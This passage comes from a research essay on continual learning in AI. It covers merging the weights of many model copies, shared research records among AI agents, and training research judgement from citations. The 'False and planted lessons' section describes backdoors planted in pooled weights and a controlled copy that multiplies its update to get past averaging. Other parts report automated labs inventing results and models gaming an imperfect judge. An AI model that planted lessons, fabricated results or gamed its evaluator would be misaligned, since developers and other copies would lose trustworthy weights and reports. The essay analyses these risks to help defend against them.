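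Google researchers have also tried changing the network itself. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay from early 2026, describes two of their designs. Titans adds a memory module whose weights change while the model is in use, especially when the input is surprising. Hope has several blocks of weights that change at different speeds, so that quick learning in one block doesn't have to overwrite older knowledge in another. The largest Titans model had 760 million parameters and the largest Hope model 1.3 billion, though the researchers also put part of the Hope design into an existing model with 8 billion. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that such designs were "probably just making the model forget a little bit less".

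Sutton is more optimistic. In the 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind the continual backprop algorithm. He and Javed have founded a company to build agents that never stop learning, and they gave this interview to an investment firm, so they have a reason to sound confident. They aim to build a mind with a trillion parameters, far larger than the models in the published Google tests.

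According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, no leading model at the start of 2026 could learn by updating its weights after release. In August, Patel still described continual learning as a future development. Cursor's Composer, which gets new weights every five hours, is probably the closest system in regular use. That is fast enough to count as continual learning for many purposes, though each copy's weights stay fixed while it works.

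Cursor's approach also avoids most of the difficulty of merging. Since the copies don't change their own weights, they can send in records of what they did, and one central model can learn from all the records by ordinary gradient averaging. A company could do the same with copies that do research. Their weights wouldn't change between updates, but their contributions could always be combined.

Long projects cause a different problem for this arrangement, because the model changes while a copy is still working. Over a two-week project, a model with new weights every five hours would go through 67 versions. The developers of Solar Open 2 record which version of the model produced each token during reinforcement learning, and exclude tokens from versions that are too old. A rule like that would exclude the early part of a long project from training. That is when a researcher chooses the question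 and the first experiments, so it probably contains most of the lessons about judgement. Developers could relax the rule, but they introduced it because learning from an outdated version's choices can make training unstable.

### One user's weights and everyone's

A model that learns from its work could keep a separate set of weights for each user, or it could put everyone's lessons into one set. Separate weights are technically simpler because nobody has to merge them, but they can be very expensive to run. A chip has to load a model's weights for each step whether it is serving one user or thousands, so companies normally serve many users together. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel estimates that a large model called DeepSeek V3 runs most efficiently when writing more than 2,400 texts at once. A person with private weights might pay over 100 times as much for the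 same work. A large company could avoid most of this extra cost because its staff and agents would keep the chip busy.

Separate weights also keep experience from being shared. If a drug company's model learns which kinds of experiment tend to fail, other companies' models won't benefit, which the drug company would probably prefer. Patel expects AI companies to offer discounts to customers who let them train on their sessions, and perhaps to refuse their best models to customers who don't. So how much research experience is pooled may depend as much on contracts as on algorithms.

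An AI company that uses copies for its own research has neither problem, because it owns all the logs and runs enough copies to use its chips efficiently. It could give each research programme its own weights and later distil them into one model. A solution to catastrophic forgetting would help each model keep what it learned, but the company would still have to combine the models.

### Training the next model on the logs

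A company could also wait, and train its next model on everything the present one did. Human science has accumulated knowledge for centuries in a similar way, even though every researcher eventually dies, because each generation teaches the next. If a million copies each worked for a week, and a new model learned from their logs a month later, it might not matter much that none of the copies had changed its own weights.

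A successor that only imitated the present model would keep its bad habits, so it has to learn from the results. Suppose that when a training run fails, the present model checks the data first in 70% of cases and lowers the learning rate first in 30%. Checking the data first solves the problem quickly 20% of the time, and lowering the rate first does so 60% of the time. If the developer trains the successor only on the quick successes, each 100 sessions will supply 14 examples of checking the data first and 18 of lowering the rate first. The successor will then lower the rate first about 56% of the time, and after another round of the same process, about 79%.

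The same arithmetic can strengthen a mistake. For example, if the developer's test counts runs as successes when they look healthy but produce a useless model, the habits that led to those runs will grow from one generation to the next. A model that has become confident in a false idea will also tend to produce more sessions based on it. Human review offers some protection against this, and so do new experimental results, since the model doesn't write those itself.

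Training the next model on what the copies learned could make continual learning unnecessary for lessons that take years to learn, such as whether a long project was worth starting. If judgement goes out of date at 2% a month, what the copies learned loses about 8% of its value during a four-month wait for the next model. In a field where judgement goes out of date at 10% a month, it loses about a third, and continual learning would be much more valuable.

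Training a later model on a copy's logs can't help that copy during its current project. In week ten, the copy may need the feel for its equipment that it developed in week two, and until its weights can change, it has only its context and notes. If Patel is right that notes can't convey such skills, copies will do worst on long projects with many unfamiliar details. Research projects are often like that, so training successors on logs probably reduces the need for continual learning without removing it.

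### False and planted lessons

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2025, Sutton described an AI that sends a copy of itself to learn something on the other side of the planet. He wondered whether the original could take the copy back in, or whether the copy would have changed too much. The distillation results suggest that a copy can change a lot and still pass on its skills, at least when it has trained on well-defined tasks.

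Sutton was more worried about corruption. He said the information that a copy brings back could contain "viruses" or "hidden goals" and change the mind that absorbs it, and that "you can lose your mind this way". He thought this would become a major computer security problem. He offered no evidence or solution, but the methods for merging weights do not distinguish true lessons from false ones.

Many false lessons will be honest mistakes. For example, a faulty instrument might lead a copy to conclude that a promising material is useless. A human researcher who makes that mistake misleads a few colleagues, and others who know better may argue with her. If the mistake enters the pooled weights, every copy will have it, and none of them will be in a good position to notice.

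Planted lessons could be worse. In *8 Predictions*, Patel asks how developers would prevent users from inserting a backdoor into a model that learns from everyone. A backdoor is harmful behaviour that appears only in response to a particular signal, so the model seems normal in ordinary tests. *Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging* (2026) also warns that merged models may inherit unsafe or biased behaviour from the models they combine.

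The danger from a false lesson depends on how the copies are merged. Averaging a thousand copies dilutes one copy's false lesson as much as a true one. But somebody who controlled that copy could multiply its weight change by 1,000 before sending it in, so that the false lesson survived at full strength. With distillation, a specialist is normally the only teacher in its field, so a corrupted one could teach its false lessons undiluted. The method that best preserves what copies learn will therefore probably also best preserve their errors.

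Developers could limit how much any one copy can change the pooled weights. They could also record which sessions each update came from, and give a new version to a few copies before the rest. If they kept earlier versions, they could go back to one when something went wrong, although they would lose the good lessons learned since. The frozen teacher that Liang and colleagues used to limit drift might also help, though they tested whether it preserved skills, not whether it kept out planted behaviour.

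Testing would have to continue for as long as the model learned. Patel suggests that governments inspect AI companies monthly or quarterly, instead of focusing on the period just before a model's release. Even then, many versions would go uninspected, because a model updated every five hours goes through about 1,750 versions a year. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* recommends monitoring models while they work and restricting which parts of them learning can change.

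Any defence that rejects unusual contributions risks rejecting discoveries too. Suppose the updates from 999 copies would leave a certain weight almost unchanged, and the update from one copy would raise it sharply. Taking the median, or middle value, would ignore the unusual update. This would defeat a lone attacker, but it would also discard a discovery that only one copy had made. To tell an attack from a discovery, somebody would have to look at what that copy had seen, and perhaps repeat its experiment.

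## Whether shared notes and records carry judgement between copies

A copy can learn a finding from a shared record, for example that a certain learning rate was too high. It has gained judgement only if it also chooses better on a problem that none of the notes mention, such as which of twenty experiments to run on an unfamiliar kind of network. In most experiments with shared records, the copies that read the notes work on the same problem as the copies that wrote them, so the results mainly measure how much repetition the notes prevent.

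### Thirteen workers and one record

*Agora* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, September 2026) describes a run at NVIDIA that spring in which 13 AI workers did research for nearly 12 days with no manager and no assigned tasks. The workers ran on three language models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4), so they weren't all copies of one model. Whenever a session ended, a new one took over, starting with little more than a short prompt and a two-page brief. The workers shared no files or conversations, so almost everything one session learned could reach the next only through the record.

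The workers had to find good starting weights for a new language model of about 120 million weights, without training it. They could draw on 141 existing models, none of which had the same dimensions as the new one. The score was the new model's bits per byte on 200 passages of web text, where lower means better prediction. Random weights scored 3.39, and a conventionally trained model of about that size scores roughly 1.0. The workers' best attempt scored 1.899, which closed 62% of the gap between the two.

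The record, called Agora, uses Git, a tool that programmers use to keep every version of their code. Each contribution is a permanent entry with a description, any code needed to repeat it, a score if there is one, and links to the earlier entries it builds on. Anyone can follow these links to see where a result came from. Tags mark an entry as a result (whether a success or a failure), an insight, a hypothesis or a verification, among other things. A hypothesis is not allowed a score, so that nobody mistakes it for a tested claim.

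Agora also rates each entry by what other workers did with it. A follow-up adds 5 points, unless the worker is following up its own entry. Reproducing the result adds 20, and a failed attempt to reproduce it subtracts 20. Before choosing what to do, a worker can look up the best results, the open hypotheses, the claims nobody has checked and the promising entries that few workers have followed up.

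The first recorded attempt copied pieces of weights from two existing models and scored 4.68, which was worse than random. The worker published this failure with an explanation. Half an hour later, it used the existing models' predictions instead of their weights and scored 2.52. It then built a table of which token tends to follow which, compressed the table into the new model's weights, and reached 2.13. Other workers refined this method. The first 18 scored entries produced about 98% of the total improvement, and the other 1,106 accounted for the last 0.03.

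The worker that posted the first failure had achieved about 85% of the final improvement within 90 minutes, so sharing can't explain most of the gain. Later work did depend heavily on the record, however. The best entry had 145 entries in its ancestry, from 15 accounts, and 115 of the 144 links between them connected work from different accounts. Workers also cited published failures when they chose what to try. For example, one worker had found that doubling the number of short contexts used to build the table made the score worse, and had published four controlled variants to show it.

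But the later gains were tiny. The last one was less than a millionth of a bit, while switching to a different type of chip can change the score in the third decimal place. The workers also chose every change by its effect on the same 200 passages, so some of the late gains may not hold for other text.

The workers posted 165 verifications of 95 results and reported no failures. The same code gives exactly the same score each time it runs on the same hardware, so a verification mostly confirms that the author reported the score correctly. It doesn't test the author's explanation. For instance, workers offered several explanations of why so many methods stalled near 1.90, but nobody tested them independently. Any failed attempt to reproduce a result would also be missing from the record if the worker didn't post it.

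By 2 May, more than a third of all activity belonged to one cluster of similar ideas, and the best score had stopped improving. The NVIDIA researchers noticed this and added displays showing which ideas were crowded. They also prompted eight of the workers to prefer neglected ideas whenever one cluster held more than 30% of activity. Within two hours of the restart, a worker got a useful result from a part of the network that nobody had yet managed to exploit. The best score then improved from about 1.904 to 1.899.

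Realising that a line of work is nearly exhausted is an important part of research judgement, and in this case people did that. The workers could read the whole history of the search, but most kept refining the leading method until the prompt changed. Zhang and colleagues can't separate the effect of the new displays from the effect of the prompt change.

They also acknowledge that measuring how much Agora sped up discovery would require a matched comparison, which they didn't run, so nobody knows how far 13 workers with private notebooks would have got with the same computing power. And because everyone worked on one problem, the run can't show whether reading its 1,703 contributions would help anyone working on a different problem.

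### Comparisons with and without sharing

Schmidgall and Moor (2025), in *AgentRxiv*, compared automated laboratories with and without access to earlier papers. Each laboratory was a team of AI agents that reviewed the literature, ran experiments and wrote papers. The laboratories looked for ways of prompting a small model, GPT-4o mini, to solve more of MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The model solved 70.2% of them with no special prompting. One laboratory read five of its own earlier papers before writing each new one, and after 40 papers its best method solved 78.2%. When Schmidgall and Moor removed its access to earlier papers, progress levelled off at about 73.8%, so notes from past work clearly helped with this problem.

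Sharing between laboratories added much less. Three laboratories that could read one another's papers averaged 78.7%, while three further runs of a laboratory working alone averaged 77.4%. Each wrote 40 papers, so the comparison is reasonably fair, but the difference is only six or seven problems out of 500 and could easily be chance. The best sharing laboratory reached 79.8%, and the three together cost $280, compared with $92 for the single laboratory that reached 78.2%. Sharing did save time, as the group reached 76.2% after seven papers and the single laboratory needed 23.

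The laboratories tracked their progress on the same test problems throughout, so all these scores are probably a little too high. Some of their papers also contained invented results, and people had to check the code and its output before they accepted a score. Invented results are especially harmful in a shared record, because copies that read them learn from experiments that never happened.

Another test of sharing is whether a copy learns as much from others' attempts as from its own. Yamanaka, Miyashita and colleagues (2026), in *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI*, tried this with ExpeL, an agent that stores its successful attempts and draws general rules from them. Ten agents with a common memory answered 50 questions each, and a single agent answered 500. The questions came from HotpotQA, where each answer requires combining facts from different articles. Both arrangements reached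 a success rate of 62%, averaged over eight repetitions. The ten agents therefore seem to have learned as much from shared attempts as the single agent did from its own, and they needed only a tenth as many rounds.

This evidence for pooling may be weaker than it looks, because the ten agents apparently answered the same 50 questions in different orders. If so, once each agent had answered ten questions, the pool would already include about 89% of the 50. An agent could then do well by looking up what had worked on the same question before. The authors also work for Kioxia, a memory chip maker that would benefit if AI systems stored more of their experience.

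Copies can also share results while they are still working. In *Learning to Share* (Fioresi, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026), three teams of agents attempted each task at the same time, with a limit of 30 steps per team. The study compared teams that shared a memory with teams that did not. The main test was GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that require finding and using information over many steps. With the model Qwen3-32B, sharing raised the success rate from 24.8% to 30.4% and cut the average time per task from 26 minutes to 15. With the stronger GPT-5.1, the success rate rose from 47.9% to 49.1%, a gain of only about two tasks, and the average time fell from 17 minutes to 13.

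Most of the benefit probably came from avoiding repeated work. Once one team has found the right web page, the others can use its contents without searching. But the system wipes the memory after each task, so the experiment can't show whether anything in it would have helped with the next one.

Fioresi and colleagues also found that when the GPT-5.1 teams shared every step, their success rate on GAIA fell to 44.2%, below the rate with no sharing. The version that reached 49.1% used a very small language model to decide which steps to share, and this filter rejected only about 15% of them. Using a general language model as the filter gave 45.8%, even though it rejected more than half of the steps in a similar test. So the choice of which steps to remove seems to matter a good deal, and removing more isn't necessarily better.

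### What carried over to other tasks and models

Fioresi and colleagues trained the filter on 33 tasks from AssistantBench, and it worked on GAIA, a different benchmark, without further training. Recognising which results other teams will need is a modest kind of judgement. But this judgement came from training and is stored in the filter's weights, so no team acquired it by reading the shared memory.

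In Schmidgall and Moor's experiment, a research result carried over to other tests. The single laboratory's best method has a model reason along several paths and combine the answers, taking into account its confidence in each. The method also raised GPT-4o mini's score on three other tests, including from 74.9% to 81.6% on questions from US medical licensing exams. Across five models, it raised average scores on three of four tests and slightly lowered them on the fourth, a set of graduate-level science questions.

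This shows that the laboratory had found something fairly general, but not that it had become better at research. Testing that would mean giving it a second research problem and seeing whether its 40 papers on the first helped it choose a better starting point, which Schmidgall and Moor didn't do.

Working methods are a more promising case, because an agent can use them on tasks that no agent in the pool has seen. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents that rewrite their own tools and instructions while the underlying language model's weights stay fixed. In the baseline, each new agent learned only from its own line of ancestors. In the group version, agents worked in pairs and also read each other's past changes, along with the log and outcome of a task each had failed.

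On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, the methods with and without sharing each produced 60 agents for around $13,000. The best agent solved 71.0% of the tasks with sharing and 56.7% without. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, each method produced 40 agents for around $1,500, and the best agent scored 88.3% with sharing and 68.3% without.

These gains are much larger than the others, and Weng and colleagues traced most of the improvement to nine tools. The best agent in the group version had eight of them, while the best baseline agent had only five. Other baseline agents had developed the missing tools but had no way to pass them on. The best shared design also improved results when other GPT and Claude models ran it. Weng and colleagues didn't test whether agents developed on one benchmark did better on the other.

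The Polyglot result is the best evidence so far that a shared record can help with new problems. The agents developed on ten tasks and then attempted 50 others they hadn't seen. Habits such as running tests before finishing could help with almost any programming task, and a research group's habits contribute to its good judgement. However, each coding task came with a clear goal and a way to check the answer, so the agents didn't have to decide which problems were worth solving.

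Nor did they learn which agents were worth developing further. Weng and colleagues chose the parents of each new pair with a fixed formula:

score = performance × √novelty

Performance is the share of tasks an agent solves, and novelty measures how much the set of tasks it solves differs from the sets solved by the agents most similar to it. An agent that solves 50% of tasks with a novelty of 0.16 scores 0.20. One that solves only 40% with a novelty of 0.36 scores 0.24, so it is more likely to become a parent. Deciding how much to favour an unusual but weaker line of work takes research judgement, and the people who wrote the formula had already made that decision.

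### How a true lesson can mislead

A lesson can be true where a copy learned it and false where another copy applies it. Suppose a very simple model outputs the sum of its n weights, which should be 1. At each training step, every weight moves by the learning rate η times the remaining error. The sum therefore moves by ηn times the error, and each step multiplies the error by

1 − ηn.

A copy trains a model with 100 weights at a learning rate of 0.001. Each step multiplies the error by 0.9, so 35% of it remains after ten steps. The copy then tries a rate of 0.015, which multiplies the error by −0.5 at each step. The output now overshoots, but by less each time, and only 0.1% of the error remains after ten steps. The copy writes in a note, "Raise the learning rate to 0.015."

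Another copy follows this advice with a model that has 200 weights. Each step multiplies the error by −2, so after ten steps the error is 1,024 times as large as at the start. The old rate of 0.001 would have worked well. Real networks are far more complicated, but larger ones often need lower learning rates, partly because, as here, the same change to each weight moves the output further when more weights contribute to it.

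Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *AREAL-RSI*, designed a format for shared findings that addresses this problem. It separates what a copy observed from what the copy thinks it means, and adds the limits of the evidence. The first copy's note might look like this:

| Part of the finding | What the copy would write |
|---|---|
| Result | After ten steps, 0.1% of the error remained at a rate of 0.015, compared with 35% at 0.001 |
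| Interpretation | The old rate was needlessly low |
| Tested conditions | A model with 100 weights, and these two rates only |
| Remaining uncertainty | Larger models might behave differently |
| References | The logs of both runs |

The second copy would then know that nobody had tried the higher rate on a model like its own, and could run a short test first. If it recorded its failure in the same format, a third copy could compare the two runs. The learning rate times the number of weights was 1.5 in the run that worked and 3 in the one that failed. The third copy might guess that this product matters, test a few more values and find that it has to stay below 2. This rule is closer to judgement than either finding, because it applies to sizes that no copy has tried. If the notes left out the conditions, a reader would find 0.015 listed as working in one and failing in the other, and could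 only conclude that one of them was wrong.

The format depends on the writer knowing which conditions matter, and the physicists whom Collins studied often didn't. Keeping the complete log is safer. Yamanaka and colleagues showed the advantage with an agent that answered questions about a company's rules and could fetch a document only 100 times. When it saved only what it needed for the current question, it used up its allowance sooner than when it kept whole documents, and did much worse after that. But raw logs take longer to read.

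A single record can also mislead because its outcome may have been luck. Yamanaka and colleagues illustrate this with three slot machines that pay out at different rates. An agent that stays with a machine after a win and switches after a loss earns much less than one that tracks each machine's average. The result is relevant here, though they admit it may seem trivial, because many shared records work in much the same way as the first agent, showing a copy only the past case most like its own.

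Zhou and colleagues also limit how many agents receive each finding. In their system, a leading agent passes findings between the others. It can tell only one other agent about an unsolved problem, so that the whole team doesn't pursue the same doubtful explanation. A solution that the sender considers well supported can go to any number of agents. Before relabelling a problem as solved, the leading agent has to attach a new piece of evidence, though the system checks only that the evidence exists, not that it proves the problem is solved.

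They tested sharing on GPU kernels, the small programs that do the heavy calculation in AI models. Four agents worked on each kernel in three arrangements: separately, with shared findings, and with shared findings plus specialised roles. The table shows how the final program's running time changed compared with separate work, so a negative number means a faster program. Astra is GPT-6 Astra, and Luna is the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna.

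| Kernel | Astra, sharing alone | Astra, sharing and roles | Luna, sharing alone | Luna, sharing and roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9% | −10% | +31% | −12% |
| 2 | −13% | −26% | +13% | −25% |
| 3 | −16% | −27% | no working program | no working program |
| 4 | −1% | −2% | −11% | −20% |

Sharing alone helped the stronger model on every kernel, but it made the weaker model's programs slower on two of the three kernels where it produced a working program. In Fioresi and colleagues' experiment, the weaker model gained more, possibly because the agents shared a different kind of information. Any model can use the contents of a web page, but it takes judgement to tell whether a trick that sped up one version of a kernel will work in another. If so, research notes help most when the reader already has good judgement.

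Zhou and colleagues didn't repeat the runs, however, so a few lucky or unlucky programs could have produced this pattern. They also didn't compare their format with bare notes, so the benefit of recording conditions and uncertainty is untested. The improvement from adding roles is more consistent, appearing in all seven cases. It suggests that agents with the same findings do better when they don't all approach the problem the same way.

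### Recording how to search

Most entries in these records describe the problem that the copies are studying. A record could also describe how the copies searched, including which kinds of choice paid off. Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Organon*, built a system that keeps both. Organon is an agent that directs a group of workers to write and improve programs, and it can change its own way of searching as it goes. It has four kinds of memory:

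- the programs it is still developing;
- a record of every program it has tried, with its score and its parents;
- what the workers found out;
- a history of the changes Organon has made to its own search methods.

The last kind is the closest to research judgement. Ahmed and colleagues give the example of a search that keeps returning to one successful family of programs while the gains shrink. Organon could add a tool that measures how much effort each family has received, change its selection rule to favour neglected families, and withdraw the new rule if it didn't help. In the Agora run, the NVIDIA researchers had to make this kind of change themselves.

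Organon beat the competing search systems on all ten tasks in one set of difficult programming problems. But it differs from those systems in many ways, so the result doesn't show how much its memory contributed. Ahmed and colleagues point out that shared notes can encourage agents to follow the current leader. A record of past choices would be less useful if every choice was to follow the leader. Organon also doesn't carry its history over from one task to the next.

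Zhou and colleagues designed their system to carry lessons from one project to another. After each project, the leading agent reviews what happened and can revise the profiles that future agents start with. A profile contains knowledge, step-by-step skills and a "research orientation", which guides which hypotheses an agent pursues. The orientation is the closest thing in these systems to written research judgement. But Zhou and colleagues haven't measured whether revised profiles improve later projects, and their system accepts revisions without evidence that they help. If research judgement is like playing the saxophone in Patel's example, a written orientation may not help much.

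### Separating findings from judgement

Shared records can clearly carry findings between copies that work on the same problem. Weng and colleagues' results are also fairly good evidence that shared records can carry tools and working habits to new tasks of the same kind. Good habits and knowledge of which approaches have failed are both part of judgement. But nobody has yet shown that reading a record makes a copy better at choosing what to investigate, and the crowding in the Agora run suggests that a complete history may not be enough for that.

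To test this directly, researchers could prepare many small research problems, each with a list of twenty possible experiments. They would run every experiment in advance to learn which three on each list were the most informative. A pool of copies would then work through some of the problems and keep a full record. Finally, fresh copies of the same model would choose two experiments for each of the remaining problems, without seeing any results. These problems would come from a different area, where none of the recorded findings gave away the answer.

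The fresh copies would work in four groups, which differ only in what they read beforehand:

1. nothing;
2. the pool's findings, without the reasons for its choices or the order in which it made them;
3. the full record, including abandoned ideas and the reason for each choice;
4. a record of the same length from an unrelated kind of work, to check whether extra reading changes the choices by itself.

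If the third group chose better than all the others, the full record would have conveyed some judgement. If the group did better only on problems like those in the record, the record would have conveyed findings but not judgement. If the second group did as well as the third on the new problems, that would suggest that copies can work out what makes a good experiment from a long enough list of results, and that the reasons add little.

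The study would have to be fairly large. If the record raised the chance of picking at least one of the three best experiments from 28%, the rate for random choices, to 40%, the researchers would need roughly 240 new problems to tell the improvement apart from luck. At twenty experiments per problem, that makes 4,800 experiments, each run only once because all four groups could use the same results. If each experiment took five minutes on one chip, the total would be 400 chip-hours, which even a university lab could run.

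However, this design would only test judgement about single experiments. To test judgement about whole projects, somebody would have to carry out all twenty options on each list, including the seventeen less useful ones, and each project could take a year.

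## Whether judgement can be trained from the record of past research

Researchers have published millions of papers, and their colleagues have judged those papers by reviewing, citing or ignoring them. If a model could learn judgement from this record, a developer could train that judgement into the weights before running any copies. Every copy would then start with something like the experience of a whole profession, and pooling would only have to add what the copies learned themselves. This approach would also avoid the doubts about written notes, because training changes the weights directly.

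Tong and colleagues drew on a record of 2.1 million papers, whereas a researcher sees the outcomes of about 20 of her own projects. But a model can learn only what the training counts as a correct answer, so the choice of that answer matters a great deal.

### Learning which paper gets cited

Tong and colleagues made 720,341 pairs of papers published up to 2024. The two papers in a pair came from the same subfield and roughly the same time, and the one with more citations counted as better. They kept a pair only if the gap was at least eight citations and at least 30% of the larger count, which rules out a pair with 100 and 80 citations, for example. About 83% of the pairs came from physics.

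They then trained language models to pick the more cited paper from the titles, abstracts and publication dates. For each pair, the model writes eight answers, each with some reasoning and a choice. Answer i earns a reward rᵢ of 1 if it picks the right paper and 0 if it doesn't. The training compares each reward with the average for that pair:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r).

Apart from some limits on how far each update can go, the training then reduces the loss

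L = −(1/8) Σ Aᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to answer i. Suppose six of the eight answers pick the right paper. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is 0.58 for each right answer and −1.73 for each wrong one. Reducing L makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight answers were right, every A would be zero and the model would learn nothing, so it learns only from pairs on which its answers differ.

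In the tests, the trained model (the judge) evaluated each pair twice, once in each order, and had to be right both times. Random guessing would succeed on 25% of pairs. The table gives the results for a model with 30 billion parameters.

| What the judge had to predict | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two new papers has more citations | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| The same, for papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
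| The same, for biology papers from a different archive | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Which conference submission reviewers rated higher | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Which paper got more attention online | 78.1% | 86.3% |

Accuracy still rose from 69.6% to 81.4% on papers that appeared after the original model's release, so that gain doesn't come from memory. The biology result is weaker because the test had only 160 pairs and the gain was nine pairs.

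GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% on the main test without any special training, and in computer science it scored 87.5% to the trained judge's 83.5%. The strongest models may therefore have picked up most of this ability from ordinary training on text, though some of the papers may also have been in GPT-5.4's training data.

Another version of the judge was trained only on computer science. Its accuracy in physics rose from 64.4% to 70.9%, compared with 81.2% for the version trained on every field, so less than two fifths of the gain carried over. Having about a tenth as many training pairs probably isn't the main reason for the smaller gain, because this version did almost as well as the full version in computer science. The result fits Sourbut's view that judgement is mostly specific to a field and that only some general habits carry over.

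All the main test pairs were fairly easy, because the winner had at least twice as many citations as the loser and at least 32 more. A researcher choosing between two experiments of her own seldom faces such a clear difference.

Papers from well-known laboratories also get more readers and therefore more citations, and a model could learn to recognise such papers by their style or subject. Tong and colleagues checked for this with 541 pairs in which both papers came from the same computer scientist, in the same subfield and the same three months, and with 245 pairs of papers on very similar topics. Training improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points in both checks, so fame and choice of topic don't explain everything the judge learned.

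Fashion is harder to rule out. A paper can attract citations because it appears just as many others start work on the same thing, and predicting that takes a different skill from knowing which experiment will be informative. The judge's success at predicting online attention suggests it learned a good deal about what people notice. Its success at predicting reviewers' ratings suggests it also learned something about quality, though that test compared only submissions from the top and bottom tenth of each year.

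### Judging before the results are in

An abstract normally reports what the researchers found, so the judge assessed finished work, but a researcher choosing a project has to decide before there are any results. Training on journals' decisions has the same weakness, because editors also see the results first. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a paper by Gong, Li and Zhou that used publication decisions in the social sciences as the correct answer.

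In December 2025, Parv Mahajan and two colleagues published an early version of *TastyBench*, a test designed to remove this advantage. Models ranked papers from summaries that left out anything depending on the results. The rankings were scored against citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gains citations, which the models predicted badly. *TastyBench* set a rough minimum for superhuman judgement at the score Gemini 2.5 Pro got when it could read each paper's whole introduction and methods section, which often contain hints of the results. Mahajan and colleagues concluded that the models' judgement wasn't superhuman, but they didn't claim it was worse than people's, partly because they suspected that citation velocity was a poor measure. One reader asked whether a human researcher could do well on the test at all.

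Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, used experts' preferences instead of citations. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them. At first, the researchers' preferences agreed 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. After they discussed their disagreements in pairs, agreement was 68% where a researcher was strongly confident, but still no better than chance otherwise. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. They estimate that other researchers agree with the chosen answer on these pairs 77% of the time.

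The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with it 60% of the time. Almost all the others, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were close to the 50% expected from guessing. The older GPT-5.4 did very well with citations, and GPT-5.6 Sol is unlikely to have worse judgement. The two tests therefore probably measure different things, and picking the more cited of two finished papers is probably much easier than picking the better of two proposals.

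With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about 10 points. A commenter in the online discussion of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the models used few tokens and couldn't search the web. Longer reasoning did help Fable 5, which scored only 48% when it reasoned briefly.

Baig and colleagues also let models read earlier judgements by the same researchers. This helped some models but not others, and the models' explanations often relied on simple rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. So a copy may not learn how experts decide from a record of their decisions, even an accurate one.

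### Learning one person's preferences

If experts often disagree, training on everybody's choices might blur together several kinds of good judgement. Some researchers have therefore tried to learn one person's preferences. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 research ideas that language models had written in response to 400 real requests. Two researchers with PhD-level training and three language models each rated every idea. Gu and colleagues trained a separate model to predict each rater's preferences, and tested each model on ideas for requests it hadn't seen.

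The model trained on the first researcher's ratings ranked pairs of ideas as she did 76.6% of the time. The model trained on the second researcher's ratings matched the first researcher's preferences almost as often, at 74.7%. For the second researcher's preferences, the figures were 80.0% with the model trained on her own ratings and 74.6% with the other model. Most of what a model learned from one researcher therefore applied to the other.

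The models trained on the three language models' ratings matched the two researchers much less well, with accuracies between 46% and 67%. This comparison isn't entirely fair, because those models also read a literature review for each request, and two people are too few to represent researchers in general. But it suggests that language models share preferences that people don't. If copies learned mainly from each other's ratings, they could easily drift further towards those preferences. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, found a similar difference in the ideas themselves. Strong models proposed reasonable ideas, but their range was narrower than that of human researchers and systematically different.

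Fan and colleagues needed far less data from each person. Seven researchers in quantum algorithms each made 15 choices between pairs of research proposals, and a system used those choices to predict ten more. It started from general preferences, then adjusted them to the individual. The score was the share of choices it predicted correctly whichever proposal came first, with more weight on choices the researcher felt sure about.

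The system scored 0.693, compared with 0.642 for the best rival method. The general preferences alone scored 0.680, so the personal adjustment made a difference of only about one choice out of 70. Two of the researchers made opposite choices on the same pairs, so real differences exist, but 15 choices are probably too few to learn them reliably. When Fan and colleagues started from Tong and colleagues' citation judge instead of their own general preferences, the score fell to 0.644.

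In both experiments, the correct answer was whatever the person preferred. Nobody checked whether the ideas they liked would have worked. Researchers get so little feedback on their choice of projects that a model could learn a person's preferences perfectly and still have poor judgement. A company could partly avoid this by training the model on the preferences of people with excellent records, although some of them will have been lucky.

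### Training a model to please a judge

Research judgement involves proposing good ideas as well as recognising them, so Tong and colleagues also trained a model to propose them. The model takes the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and generates eight ideas for follow-up work. A judge trained on citations compares all 28 pairs of ideas, and each idea's reward is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins. An idea that wins five gets 5/7, or about 0.71.

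To test the trained model, Tong and colleagues had three language models predict which of two ideas would get more citations and used the majority answer. The trained model, which has 30 billion parameters, beat its untrained version in 81.5% of comparisons, and in 83.0% when both started from papers published after those used in training. It also won 61% of comparisons with GPT-5.2, but only 43% with Gemini 3 Pro.

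These results may reflect which writing language models rate highly more than which research is worth doing. When Tong and colleagues repeated the training with a judge that had never been trained on citations, the resulting model still won 73.0% of comparisons with its untrained version. So about three quarters of the improvement over an even 50% didn't depend on learning from citations. The untrained judge may already have had some ability to judge research, or the training may have taught a style that all language models rate highly. Nobody carried out the ideas, which is the only way to settle this.

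When a model is trained against an imperfect judge of any kind, its scores can keep rising after its ideas have stopped improving. For example, if the judge gives higher scores both for better ideas and for more confident abstracts, the model will probably learn to write confident abstracts first, because that is easier.

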